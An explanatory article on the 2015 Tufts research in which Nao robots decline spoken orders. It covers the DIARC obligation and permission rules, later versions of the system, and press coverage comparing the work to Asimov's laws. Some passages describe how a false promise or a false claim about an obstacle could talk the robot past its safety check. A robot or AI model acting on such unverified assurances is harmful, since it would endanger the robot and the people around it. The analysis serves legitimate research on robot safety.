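# The Tufts robots that refused unsafe orders, and the claim that they broke Asimov's Second Law

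## What the Tufts researchers showed in 2015

In November 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, researchers at Tufts University in Massachusetts, presented a short paper on how a robot might turn down an order and explain why. In three accompanying videos, small humanoid robots declined spoken commands. The work belongs to human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. It reached a public well beyond that field because news sites presented it as robots learning to disobey.

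Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, give a transcript of the best-known video, in which a robot stands on a table top. A person tells the robot to sit down and then to stand up. Each time it answers "Okay" and does so. The person then tells it to walk forward. The robot is facing the edge of the table, and it replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeats the order, and the robot answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person says, "I will catch you." The robot answers "Okay", and when the person gives the order a third time, it walks.

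Briggs and Scheutz later retold the scene for general readers in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, adding that the robot stepped off the table into the person's arms. They acknowledge that the robot had little basis for changing its answer. They call it "credulous" because the only danger it could sense was a hazard ahead of it, and a malicious person could have persuaded it to walk off the table and then let it fall.

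Scheutz directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts and is a professor of cognitive and computer science. Briggs worked with him there while earning a joint doctorate in the same two subjects. Briggs was a postdoctoral fellow at the US Naval Research Laboratory by the time Mirsky (2016) interviewed him about the research in *Getting Robots to Say No*. Scheutz and Briggs used Naos, humanoid robots from Aldebaran Robotics that are 23 inches (about 58 cm) tall and weigh 9.5 pounds (a little over 4 kg). A Nao has cameras, sonar sensors that can detect obstacles and other hazards, and loudspeakers on its head.

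The laboratory runs its Naos on its own control software, DIARC (DIARC/ADE in the paper). DIARC converts a spoken sentence into a statement of what the speaker wants, compares that with its stored facts and goals, and then starts an action or produces a spoken answer. In a "refusal" in the videos, the program produces a sentence that includes a reason and starts no movement.

### The problem the paper addressed

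Most research on robots that take spoken orders tries to widen the range of orders they can carry out. Briggs and Scheutz instead consider what happens as robots become able to do more. People will expect more of them, and someone will eventually ask a robot to do something it can do but, in the circumstances, should not. Briggs described this to Mirsky as a "reverse problem."

Most of the two researchers' examples are set in the home, and the people in them are more often careless than malicious. In the Scientific American article, a busy owner sends a household robot to fetch olive oil for a salad and then tells it to pour, without noticing that the robot is still in the kitchen. The robot pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. Scheutz gives more examples in Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (2016), such as an order to run the garbage disposal while spoons and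 knives are stuck in it. In each case the robot understands the words and can carry out the order, but the speaker has overlooked something that makes it unsafe.

Robots could already decline some orders in 2015, but according to Briggs and Scheutz, most systems needed only two reasons for refusing: the robot did not know how to do the task, or it was unable to. Other researchers had worked on generating explanations for tasks that are impossible to satisfy. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to make autonomous systems reason about the ethics of their own actions, had proposed ways to rule out wrongful acts. In the interview with Mirsky, Briggs gave the example of the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech proposed for military robots. It would allow or block an order to use lethal force by comparing the robot's best knowledge of the situation with a formal version of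 the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

Briggs and Scheutz write that no single architecture could yet handle every category of reason for declining an order and also generate the matching explanation. They present their additions to DIARC as only a first step toward one.

The explanation matters as much as the refusal. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, points out that a stated reason lets the person supply whatever was lacking. In the table-edge exchange, the person could answer "I will catch you" because the robot had said "it is unsafe". A bare "no" would not have prompted that offer.

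### Understanding an order and accepting it

In the paper, a "directive" is any utterance meant to get the listener to do something, such as an order, request or instruction. Its theory of how listeners deal with directives comes from the study of conversation. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark described mutual understanding as a process in four stages: the two parties attend to each other, the listener perceives that the speaker has addressed them, the listener grasps the literal meaning, and, in the stage Clark called uptake, the listener works out what the speaker intends.

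Briggs and Scheutz also use a distinction between weak and strong uptake from a 2014 thesis by Julian Schlöder. Weak uptake means recognising the speaker's intention, while strong uptake also requires accepting the proposal. Their example is the question "Could you deliver the package?" A listener can recognise this as a request for a delivery without agreeing to make one. If a robot treated understanding a request as agreeing to it, it would have no point at which it could refuse.

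A listener can properly accept a directive only if certain conditions hold, which linguists call felicity conditions. Briggs and Scheutz list five for robots, each phrased as a question that the robot's software has to answer. Some of the everyday examples below come from the researchers' later articles.

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do the task? A household robot with no program for ironing has to decline an order to iron a shirt.
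2. Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it, both now and normally? With a broken arm it cannot carry a tray, though last week it could.
3. Goal priority and timing: can the robot do it right now? If it is halfway through helping someone out of a chair, the laundry has to wait.
4. Social role and obligation: does the robot's social role oblige it to do this? In the Scientific American article, a prankster in a park orders a care robot to fetch him a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a bench. He has no standing to send it anywhere.
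5. Normative permissibility: would the task violate a normative principle, that is, a rule about what one ought or ought not to do? Scheutz's case in Robohub is a robot car whose owner tells it to back up while the dog is sleeping in the driveway behind it.

The questions about capacity and timing sound alike because both contain the word "now". Briggs and Scheutz seem to have meant capacity to cover a robot whose arms are broken and timing to cover a robot that is busy, since they list the two as separate situations for later testing.

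In the 2015 version, the fifth condition covers only whether the task violates "any normative principle". The retelling in Scientific American adds that this includes the possibility of needless damage to the robot itself. The addition fits the table-edge scene, in which only the Nao was at risk.

The two researchers wanted robots to handle all five conditions at least in a rudimentary way, but they write that reasoning about them as well as a person does will remain an open research challenge for the foreseeable future. Even not knowing how to do a task, which looks like the simplest ground for refusal, gets complicated once a robot can learn. The robot would then have to consider whether it could learn the task, from whom, and whether it could do so in the time the speaker had in mind.

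### The two obstacle videos

The other two videos replace the table edge with an obstacle. The paper covers them in two sentences and gives no transcript, so the detail comes from journalists who watched them. The fullest description is in Gephardt Daily's *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’*, a report from the news agency UPI. A robot that gives its name as Shafer stands in front of a wall of stacked objects and refuses to walk through it because "there is an obstacle ahead". The person explains that the obstacle is "not solid", and Shafer walks forward and knocks the wall over. Ackerman likewise describes a wall that the human knows is not solid. As at the table edge, the robot states a hazard, the person says something that removes the objection, and the robot goes ahead. Here the person gives a fact about the wall, whereas at the table the person made a promise.

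The remaining video ends differently. A robot named Dempster faces a similar obstacle, and the person tries to get past its refusal by telling it to switch off its obstacle detection. Armbrecht, in *What if robots learn to say no?*, quotes Dempster's reply as "You are not authorized to do that." This objection is about the speaker's authority, so new information about the wall would not resolve it.

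Gephardt Daily says the robot answered as it did because it did not trust the human. The paper's explanation is more precise and depends on the human's rank. Briggs and Scheutz say the video demonstrates a refusal for lack of the appropriate social relationship, and their rules let a supervisor give ordinary orders but reserve certain others for an administrator. Presumably an administrator could have got the detection switched off with the same words.

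As for which robot did what, Armbrecht and the UPI report agree on Shafer at the wall and Dempster in the authorisation video. Armbrecht also gives the name Dempster to the robot at the table edge. The paper names none of them. (The names are presumably a nod to Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence.)

The videos show robots refusing orders for reasons of safety and authority. None of these descriptions includes a robot that refuses because it does not know how to do something, is physically unable to or is busy. The paper concentrates on reasons less familiar than those. The researchers gave the table-edge video a modest title on YouTube, "Simple Natural Language Interaction with Consequence Reasoning", which survives in an image caption in Robohub's *What’s new in robotics this week?* (2015).

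### How far the work had got

Briggs and Scheutz's paper was part of a symposium called AI for Human-Robot Interaction, one of six that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, held concurrently that autumn. Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016) report in *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* that it ran from 12 to 14 November at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, although some news reports put it in nearby Washington. The organisers' programme on the AI-HRI site lists a short talk by Briggs and Scheutz on the morning of 13 November, the first of seven in a fifty-minute session. The symposium took short papers of up to four pages and full papers of up to eight. Theirs is five pages long, including references.

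Briggs and Scheutz describe their videos as "proof-of-concept interactions". The videos show that the software could produce these exchanges on a real robot. Briggs and Scheutz report no test subjects or success rates, and they do not say how many attempts a video took. The videos also leave a large gap for a system meant to handle ordinary speech, because a viewer cannot tell what would have happened if the person at the table had said "I've got you" or "don't worry" instead of "I will catch you".

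The researchers wrote that the approach still needed "more systematic and open-ended evaluations", and they proposed two. One would not use a physical robot. They would list various direct and indirect orders and various situations (the robot is working normally, it is busy, its arms are broken), run the combinations through the language software with simulated speech, and check whether the answers made sense and seemed helpful. They could then turn the dialogues into short written scenes and ask people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate how appropriate, helpful or informative each answer was.

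In the other evaluation, each participant would come to the laboratory and tell a Nao, in their own words, to find and knock down coloured towers of soda cans. The researchers would use the transcripts and a questionnaire, with questions such as how cooperative the robot seemed, to assess how well the system understood people and answered them.

An earlier study from the laboratory also used soda-can towers and is easy to confuse with this one. Briggs and Scheutz published it in 2014, but the Scientific American article describes it directly after the table-edge scene. In the earlier study, a Nao robot finished building a red tower as the test subject came in, and said it was proud of the tower. In one group, the robot obeyed when told to knock the tower down, and every subject had it do so. In the other group, the robot protested, was kneeling and making a sobbing noise by the third order,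 and obeyed only if ordered a fourth time; 12 of the 23 subjects in that group left the tower standing.

Those figures measure how people respond when a robot objects. They don't show whether a robot can tell a bad order from a good one, because its protests were scripted. They are also hard to interpret as evidence about people. Briggs told Mirsky that some subjects may have given up simply because they concluded, after several protests, that the robot could not do the task.

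Several journalists related the 2015 videos to the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". Ackerman's article opens with the laws. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people or to stand by while they come to harm. Under the Second, it "must obey the orders given it by human beings" unless those orders conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it "must protect its own existence" unless this conflicts with the First or Second. Briggs and Scheutz do not mention Asimov in the 2015 paper.

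## How the robot decided whether to obey

DIARC, the laboratory's control software, put every spoken order through the same series of checks. Briggs and Scheutz describe the checks and the logical rules behind the most important ones. Their description is detailed enough to trace how the person's words led to the robot's answers in the table-edge conversation, up to the point where the person says "I will catch you."

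DIARC represents the order "Walk forward" as want(commX, movedOneMeter(self)), where "commX" stands for the person giving orders and "self" for the robot. In this form, the person wants a result (the robot has moved one metre) rather than a particular movement. DIARC's dialogue component, which handles conversation, then works through four questions.

1. Is this a directive for me to do something? The component looks for a statement that the speaker wants the robot to do something. If there is none, the other checks do not apply.
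2. Do I know how to do it? The component queries the goal manager, the part of DIARC that runs actions, for a way to bring about the result. If the goal manager has none, the robot replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
3. Does my reasoning lead me to adopt the goal? The belief component, which holds the robot's stored facts and draws conclusions from them, applies a set of rules about obligation and permission. If they do not yield a goal, the dialogue component looks up which facts were responsible and builds a refusal from them, such as "But, it is unsafe."
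4. Did the goal fail? If the goal manager reports a failure and a reason for it, the robot states the reason, as in "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." If there is no recorded reason, it says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

An order that passes every check gets "Okay."

The sequence of the checks affects which reason the person hears. A robot that does not know how to carry out a harmful order stops at the second question and says it does not know how, without reaching the rules about harm. The person could reasonably conclude that it would have obeyed if it had known how. In a 2025 experiment, reported in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied the similar problem of orders that are both wrong and physically difficult for the robot, such as telling a Nao to throw a cup of hot coffee at someone. They varied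 how wrong and how difficult the order was and recorded which reply people preferred. The results suggest that a robot should consistently give the moral reason and add the practical one only in some situations.

### The seven rules

The third check depends on seven rules. In these rules, α is an agent (here the robot), β is the person and φ is the goal. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies".

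(1) obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Under rule 1, the robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and does not have permission to refrain. Permission to refrain therefore always blocks the goal, whereas in ordinary life someone who has permission to skip a meeting can still go. Scheutz described the safety principle in The Conversation in 2016 as "you are allowed to not perform it", but the 2015 rules have no step at which the robot weighs the order against the danger and goes ahead anyway.

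Three rules determine whether there is an obligation.

(2) obl₁(α, β, φ) ∨ … ∨ oblₙ(α, β, φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

(3) want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₁(α, β, φ)

(4) want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₂(α, β, φ)

Under rule 2, one social role is enough to give the robot an obligation. Under rule 3, the robot is obligated to do what its superior wants, unless the goal is on a list reserved for administrators. Rule 4 gives administrators authority over only those reserved goals, so an administrator presumably also counts as a superior under rule 3. Otherwise, an administrator could change the robot's protected settings but could not give it ordinary orders, such as telling it to sit down.

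The last three rules deal with permission to refrain.

(5) unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)

(6) ∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

(7) ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))) ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))

Rule 5 gives every agent (∀α, "for all α") permission not to do something unsafe. Under rule 6, a goal is unsafe if it might harm at least one agent (∃α, "for some α"). The robot is an agent, so possible damage to the robot is enough to make a goal unsafe. Under rule 7, which is specific to this scene, moving forward one metre may harm the robot if there is no support ahead, unless the software has an exception on record.

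Rule 6 applies in the same way whether the harm is a scratch or a fatal injury, and whether it is remotely possible or nearly certain. Under the rules, a danger the robot has no information about also counts as no danger, which is why the robot initially accepted the order to walk off the table.

### From "Sit down" to "But, it is unsafe"

The robot accepts the orders to sit and stand. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) goes through the decision step by step. The robot knows both actions, the speaker has the authority to order them, and no rule makes either impermissible. The robot adopts each goal, detects no failure and says "Okay."

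The first "Walk forward" also passes the third check. The speaker outranks the robot and walking is not a reserved goal, so rule 3 produces an obligation. The belief component has no information yet about the edge of the table, so rules 5 to 7 do not permit the robot to refrain, and the goal is sent to the goal manager.

The goal manager runs its script for moving forward, which switches on the sonar sensors to look for hazards. When the sensors detect no support in front of the robot, the goal manager marks the goal as FAILED. It stores the fact that there is no support ahead and the fact that this is why the goal failed. The dialogue component finds the second fact and turns it into "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

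This reply is a failure report, although it sounds like a judgement about safety. The robot had accepted the order, and a hazard check inside the walking script then stopped it. *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2017) includes another conversation with the same sequence. A Nao called Shafer is told "Go straight please". It answers "Okay..." while the goal is still in progress, and apologises only when the goal manager reports that the goal has failed.

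When the person at the table repeats the order, the stored fact about the missing support changes the outcome. Moving forward may harm the robot (rule 7), which makes the action unsafe (rule 6) and gives the robot permission to refrain (rule 5). Rule 1 then produces no goal, and the software does not submit the order to the goal manager, so this time the walking script and its sonar check never run. The dialogue component searches for an explanation, proves that the action is unsafe, and produces "But, it is unsafe."

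Only this reply comes from the rules about obligation and permission. If the person had given up after hearing about the missing support, the video would have shown that the robot was good at detecting hazards, but not the reasoning that the paper was about.

### How "I will catch you" worked

The 2015 paper's line-by-line explanation stops just before the promise, but Rule 7 does allow for such a promise. If the software recorded an exception, the missing support would no longer imply possible harm. The robot would lose its permission to refrain, and the supervisor's order would produce a goal again.

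Briggs and Scheutz do not explain how a spoken promise became an exception. Nothing in the seven rules connects catching with falling, or a person's stated intention with what will actually happen.

Their later work explains only part of this. Under a general rule in the 2017 paper, when a speaker tells the robot something, the robot records that the speaker wants it to believe the statement. In Shafer's conversation, the person says "The obstacle is not solid", the robot says "Okay", and it walks at the next order. Briggs and Scheutz refer readers to the 2015 paper for how new facts remove an objection, but that paper does not spell it out. The 2021 account says only that, in the table scene, the third check no longer indicates potential harm "because of the additional information". The abstract of Briggs's 2016 dissertation, *Toward Dialogue and Reasoning Mechanisms*, covers reasoning about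 speakers' intentions, social roles and moral norms, but does not mention the promise or exceptions to safety rules.

These accounts have a second gap, at the fourth check. The first attempt to walk failed because the sonar found no support. The promise did not make the table any longer, so if the robot ran the same script again, the sonar should have given the same reading and the goal should have failed again. None of the accounts explains why the goal did not fail the second time.

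A later description of the software makes this harder to understand. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues write in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* that the goal manager tests an action's conditions by direct observation where it can and uses stored knowledge only where it can't. If a condition is not met, it cancels the action. In a robot that worked this way, a sonar reading would presumably override a promise. The 2015 script may have worked differently, perhaps skipping the hazard check once an exception was on record. Without the code I can only guess, but the simplest possibility is that the researchers wrote a rule for this demonstration linking the promise to the exception, as they had written the other rules by hand.

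The promise alone also did not make the robot move. The paper's flowchart has a step that deletes the speaker's "want" from the robot's beliefs. That step probably follows a refusal, which would explain why the person had to say "Walk forward" a third time.

### The order to switch off obstacle detection

Briggs and Scheutz say only that the video about authority uses rules 3 and 4, but those rules are enough to reconstruct the refusal. The person wants the robot to turn off obstacle detection, which must be one of the reserved goals, so rule 3 produces no obligation even if the person is the robot's supervisor. Rule 4 would produce one only if the person were an administrator, which they are not. Without an obligation from either role, rule 2 does not apply, and rule 1 yields no goal. The robot answers, "You are not authorized to do that."

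The safety rules play no part in this, so the order would fail even in an empty room.

The rank requirement only prevents a supervisor without sufficient authority from switching off obstacle detection. That supervisor can still tell the robot that the wall is not solid, and in the other obstacle video the robot walks into the wall after hearing this. A false statement from someone of lower rank could therefore lead to the same collision. The 2015 paper also does not describe how the robot would establish who was speaking.

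### The limits of the 2015 system

The researchers hand-wrote both the rules and the functions that turn a failed check into a spoken reason. Briggs and Scheutz call the function that explains a rejected goal "hand-crafted" and say they want a more general mechanism. The paper describes no way for the robot to learn a new hazard, norm or explanation.

The example has only one safety principle, and it depends on someone having described each danger in advance. Rule 7 concerns the robot moving forward with no support ahead, so it would not help with an order to push a cup off the table onto someone's foot. In The Conversation, Scheutz described a harder case in which a child tells a robot to throw a ball out of a window. The ball might land harmlessly in the yard, or in a busy street where it makes a driver swerve. A child could also pretend to play catch and then duck so that the ball goes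 through the open window. To detect the danger, the robot would need information about windows, traffic and the child's intentions. Scheutz wrote that the laboratory's programs were "still a long way" from handling such cases.

The robot also could not check the promise to catch it at the table. The researchers describe nothing that would have let it confirm that the person was close enough, had free hands or had kept earlier promises. Their word "credulous" is fair, because the exception changed the robot's conclusion whether or not the promise was true.

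### What later versions added

*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a more developed version of DIARC. This version checks, in order, whether the speaker has authority, whether the robot is capable of the task, whether it is obligated or permitted to do it, and whether the task conforms to its norms. The 2015 version first checked whether the robot knew how to do the task. The researchers demonstrate each of the four checks with a conversation, using a Nao and a PR2, a larger wheeled robot with arms that can grasp objects.

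In one conversation, a person asks the robot for a mug that belongs to someone called Ravenna. The robot refuses because it needs Ravenna's permission. The software builds its explanation from the conditions of the rule that blocked the action, which are that the mug belongs to Ravenna and that she has not given permission. This improves on the hand-written explanations of 2015 because the stated reason comes directly from the reasoning that produced the refusal.

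Another conversation shows some learning. A robot without legs says it does not know how to do a squat, so the person teaches it the steps: raise your arms, crouch down, stand up, lower your arms. When the person asks again, the robot goes through the new script, finds that it does not know how to crouch, and gives that as its reason for not squatting.

The conversation closest to the table-edge scene begins with an order to walk backward. The robot refuses because it has no rear sensors. The person says the area behind it is safe, and the robot replies that it cannot know this "because I do not trust you." In this version, the robot must have a person on record as trusted before it accepts a fact from them that it cannot verify, so a stranger's assurance would no longer be enough.

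That does not cover a trusted person who lies or makes a mistake. It also does not settle what happened at the table, where the robot did have a working sensor and the person's promise conflicted with its reading. Scheutz and colleagues also note that a robot that openly says whom it trusts could help an impostor decide whom to imitate.

In the last of the four conversations, a person tells the robot to let go of a knife it is holding with its arms raised, and the robot answers that releasing the knife is unsafe. The reasoning closely resembles rules 6 and 7, with a hand-written rule that dropping a knife in this position could harm a person in front of the robot. But every action must now meet a safety condition, whereas in 2015 the robot was permitted to refrain from dangerous actions. The researchers still describe these methods as "very limited". A robot would also need to consider long-term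 effects and risks to people not directly involved, often while someone waited impatiently for it to act.

In more recent work at Tufts, *Sous Chef?*, Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson (2025) used DIARC to teach a team of robots fast-food assembly tasks. People explained the tasks in conversation, and the robots could perform them immediately.

Other projects examine large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to evaluate these models as language interfaces for robots. It also describes a trade-off between systems that people can inspect and verify and those that cope with noisy, varied speech. In the table-edge scene, a language model would probably recognise "I've got you" as the same promise as "I will catch you", but with hand-written rules, a researcher who has the code can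 find out exactly why the robot walked.

Understanding norms is a separate problem from understanding varied speech. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduced SNIC, a set of test cases that measure how well language models can use norms to work out what a speaker is referring to.

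## What the press reported, checked against the paper

Most of what the public read about the Tufts robots seems to go back to one article. Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, wrote it in the week after the symposium, and by 21 November 2015 another site had reposted its opening as *How do you teach a robot to say no to a human?* General news sites picked up the story a few days later. On 25 November the news agency UPI released a report, which Gephardt Daily carried, and The Next Web published *These defiant robots are learning to reject human orders* (2015). On the 26th the Daily Star in Bangladesh reran the UPI story and Elektor published *Robots Learn How to Say No* (2015). On the 27th Robohub included the research in its weekly round-up and Neatorama published *Robots Learn to Disobey Humans*. Slate's *Teaching a Robot to Say "No"* (2015) followed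 in December, and on New Year's Eve someone posted Ackerman's article to the discussion site MetaFilter as *But, It Is Unsafe* (2015).

Several sites named their sources. The Next Web credited Spectrum and Quartz, so Quartz must have published by 25 November. ZME Science cited IEEE for its account of felicity conditions, and Robohub quoted three paragraphs of Ackerman's text. Neatorama credited the humorist Dave Barry and quoted the paper secondhand from the Daily Mail.

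UPI's writer was probably working from Ackerman's article, although UPI named no other outlet. Ackerman had written that Briggs and Scheutz presented the work "last week" at the symposium in Washington, D.C. UPI used almost the same words on 25 November, twelve days after the talk, when "last week" was no longer true. Similarly, iHLS's *A Robot Refusing An Order* describes the robot facing "a wall it could easily smash", a phrase that also appears in Quartz. Outlets that agree on a detail may therefore not have checked it separately.

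### Claims that do not match the paper

The usual verb in the headlines was "learn". It appeared in UPI, The Next Web and Elektor, and in Vice's *Robots Are Learning How to Say ‘No’ to Humans*. Ronson's article for the website Inverse, *This Robot Has Learned How to Say 'No' to Human Demands*, described the learning as complete. But the researchers wrote the rules by hand, and during the conversation the robot acquired only a few facts from its sonar and from the person. In a footnote to their 2014 study with the soda-can towers, Briggs and Scheutz had already warned against a similar misreading, explaining that they did not mean a robot had worked out moral rules "without prior human instruction or programming." The word is mostly harmless as loose shorthand for "researchers are programming robots to", and Ronson's text does credit the researchers with "a complex algorithm". But "learn"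 misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the robot could find new grounds for refusal by itself.

UPI also called refusing an order a "previously unheard-of task" for a robot. This is wrong, and the paper's reference list includes a counterexample. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) described a system that turned plain-language instructions into a program for controlling a robot. If no program could satisfy the instructions, the system gave the user a short explanation of the cause. Elektor was more careful, reporting that most robots could already signal that they were physically unable to do a task. The passage that Neatorama took from the Daily Mail also mentioned the excuses that existing systems already used, "lack of knowledge or lack of ability".

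ZME Science made a stronger claim about the promise to catch the robot, writing that "the robot didn't have these exact conditions preprogrammed" and that language processing gave it a general sort of understanding of what the person meant. But according to the paper, Briggs and Scheutz had already written an exception clause into rule 7 that allowed a reassurance to take effect. The exact sentence "I will catch you" may not have been programmed, but nothing in the paper supports the idea that the robot understood what catching is.

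The most consequential error was Quartz's report that the robot refused to walk through the wall because the person giving the order "wasn't trusted." Quartz merged two videos. In both, the robot objects to walking because there is an obstacle in the way. In one of them, the person then orders it to switch off obstacle detection, and the robot refuses that order because of the person's rank. iHLS repeated Quartz's version and added that the manoeuvre "could endanger lives", although only a two-foot robot and a stack of objects were at risk.

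Other outlets, including UPI, described the authority video more accurately but added the idea of trust. The Next Web referred to "authority, or trust". International Business Times went further, saying the robot ignored people with whom it lacked a relationship "at a high level of trust". The word "trust" does not appear in the 2015 paper. Readers of these articles would probably conclude that the robot could judge whether a person was reliable, but the table-edge video depends on the robot accepting a promise it could not check.

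International Business Times also wrote that a human could "override" the robot's "personal ethics system". But in the table demonstration, repeating the order did not make the robot obey, and the person had to give it new information. The "ethics system" consisted of one safety principle.

The Next Web misread the remaining obstacle video. It said the video repeated the authority scene with a person who had the necessary authorisation, and ZME Science, which had the same three videos in the same order, gave the same account. In fact, as UPI and Vice both report, the person told the robot that the obstacle was not solid. The Next Web's version would make the two videos a controlled comparison, in which the robot obeys the same order once the speaker has a higher rank. The researchers' rules imply that result, but none of the videos shows it.

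Quartz made a smaller error with the fifth condition. It changed the paper's "normative principle" to "any sort of normal principle" and explained that it is "normal" not to hurt people. Armbrecht, writing for the World Economic Forum, has "normal principal". Quartz's explanation fails in Scheutz's example of the car and the sleeping dog, where backing out of a driveway is normal but still wrong. The explanation sounds right because not hurting people is both usual and required.

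Ackerman's own mistake is understandable. He wrote that the robot refused at the table edge because it knew it would fall, so walking forward "violates a normative principle". That explains only the second reply, "But, it is unsafe", since the first was a failure report. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching the video, and the paper explains the difference in only a few paragraphs near the end. Elsewhere Ackerman caught a point that most others missed. He first wrote that the robot shouldn't do things it knows are dangerous, then corrected himself to say that an act is acceptable if the robot "doesn't know that it's dangerous", which is how the rules work.

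### What the coverage got right

Readers could learn a good deal about the research from this coverage. Of eighteen news articles and blog posts about the videos, eight printed the five conditions as a list, and two more, Ronson's and The Asian Age's *Teaching robots to say No*, included all five in the text. Seven reported that the robot changed its answer after the person offered to catch it, even though this detail least suits a story about rebellion.

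Slate and Vice both reported the robot's landing and its "Ouch", but Slate said it walked off the edge "cheerfully" and Vice said it did so "hesitantly". Ackerman joked about "a failed catch", whereas Slate's writer thought the researcher had kept his word.

Ronson pointed out that the robot could just as well have asked why it should trust the person, and that a person who lied could have let it fall. Briggs and Scheutz made the same criticism of their own robot in Scientific American about a year later.

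The alarm was mostly in the headlines and the jokes. Business Insider's *Thank God someone is now teaching robots to disobey human orders* welcomed the work and argued that people giving robots bad orders were a greater threat than robots acting on their own. The Next Web began by calling the robots "defiant" and ended by saying that a robot that doesn't follow orders "could just save your life." The Asian Age similarly went from "slightly troubling" to potentially life-saving. Garrett (2015), in *GEEKERY*, a post on the gaming site Bell of Lost Souls, hailed "our future robot overlords" and then explained that the system was nowhere near sentience or free will. Cornish, in *Robots are being taught to say "No" to humans*, joked about HAL and the Terminator but also gave a sensible example of a robot that declines to knock down a supporting wall.

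Neatorama's post was entirely a joke, so it isn't evidence that the press panicked. It called the research "an extraordinarily reckless act" and suggested combining it with robots that use human bodies for energy.

ZME Science, which drew on Spectrum, seems to have taken Ackerman's joke seriously. Ackerman asked whether the researchers were "setting a dangerous precedent that could doom humanity", and answered, "Sure, maybe." ZME Science ended by stating that the work "sets a dangerous precedent", and proposed an international legal framework to control which rules developers may put into robots.

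The Daily Mail's headline had the worst reputation. The following year, Digital Trends' *Before robots get smarter, they must learn to say ‘no’* called it "cartoonish" and said it speculated about robots subjugating humanity. Digital Trends admitted to making such jokes itself, but argued that they can make it harder for researchers to get their message across.

### Where Asimov came in

Ackerman opened with the Three Laws and ended by saying that the second and third "get switched here", because the robot ignores orders that would lead it to harm itself. Robohub reprinted that sentence. Seven of the eighteen pieces refer to Asimov.

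The outlets disagree about what the comparison with Asimov's laws shows. International Business Times said the research should sound familiar, because a robot that can refuse a command was the "primary premise" of the Three Laws. It also mentioned the law Asimov added later, which forbids harm to humanity as a whole. iHLS also found the system similar to the laws, because both should make robots safer to live with. ZME Science presented the two as opposites, saying that Asimov's robots must obey, while the Tufts researchers "use their own set of rules" under which a robot can refuse. Business Insider wrote that the work "evokes" the laws but makes the second "decidedly more complicated", since the robots have more reasons to refuse than possible harm to a human. Garrett only asked readers whether they were ready for robots built to follow Asimov's rules.

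The disagreement arises partly because the Second Law requires robots to obey humans but allows an exception. International Business Times was referring to the exception, while ZME Science was referring to the duty to obey.

It is unclear how many of these writers got the idea from Spectrum. ZME Science and Robohub had certainly seen Ackerman's article, but anyone writing about robots and orders might think of Asimov unprompted. In the MetaFilter thread, one reader asked why no one had mentioned the Three Laws yet, and another replied that they were in the opening sentence of the linked article.

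None of the eighteen pieces states that the robots broke one of Asimov's laws. Ackerman's phrase "get switched" comes closest. Robohub once published a headline about a robot breaking the First Law, but it referred to a security robot that had knocked down a toddler in a shopping centre.

### How far the researchers invited it

Only one of the phrases that now link the research with disobedience, the paper's title, predates the first articles. "Sorry, I Can't Do That" echoes HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew and refuses to open a door for a survivor. UPI called the title a nod to HAL. The paper never mentions the film, but it cites an earlier robotics paper by Raman and colleagues whose title includes the "Dave" of HAL's line, so the echo is probably deliberate. The title also gave journalists a way to begin their stories, and Vice and Cornish both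 began with HAL's line.

In their paper, Briggs and Scheutz write of "rejecting directives" and never use the word "disobey". That word came from journalists and bloggers. It appears in the headlines of Business Insider, Robohub and Neatorama, and both Slate and Vice wrote that the researchers were teaching robots to "disobey direct orders".

In April 2016 Scheutz ended his essay for The Conversation, which Time also ran, with the claim that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey." The word "obey" seems to refer to ethical principles, since the essay describes robots rejecting orders that violate "an ethical principle the robot is programmed to obey". Without that context, the line sounds like a paradox. According to Inverse's *Tufts Roboticist Calls for Machine Morals*, the news site Today Online published the essay with that line as its title. Inverse used part of the line in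 its own headline.

The Scientific American article went online on 25 October 2016 as "Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us 'No'" and appeared in print in January 2017 as "The Case for Robot Disobedience". Magazine editors often choose titles, so the second may not have been the researchers' idea, but the text opens with HAL and has a section headed "Revisiting Asimov's Laws". According to the subtitle, readers should not worry about disobedient machines. When Mirsky interviewed Briggs about the article, Briggs did not use the word "disobedience" and spoke of robots reasoning about when it is appropriate to act.

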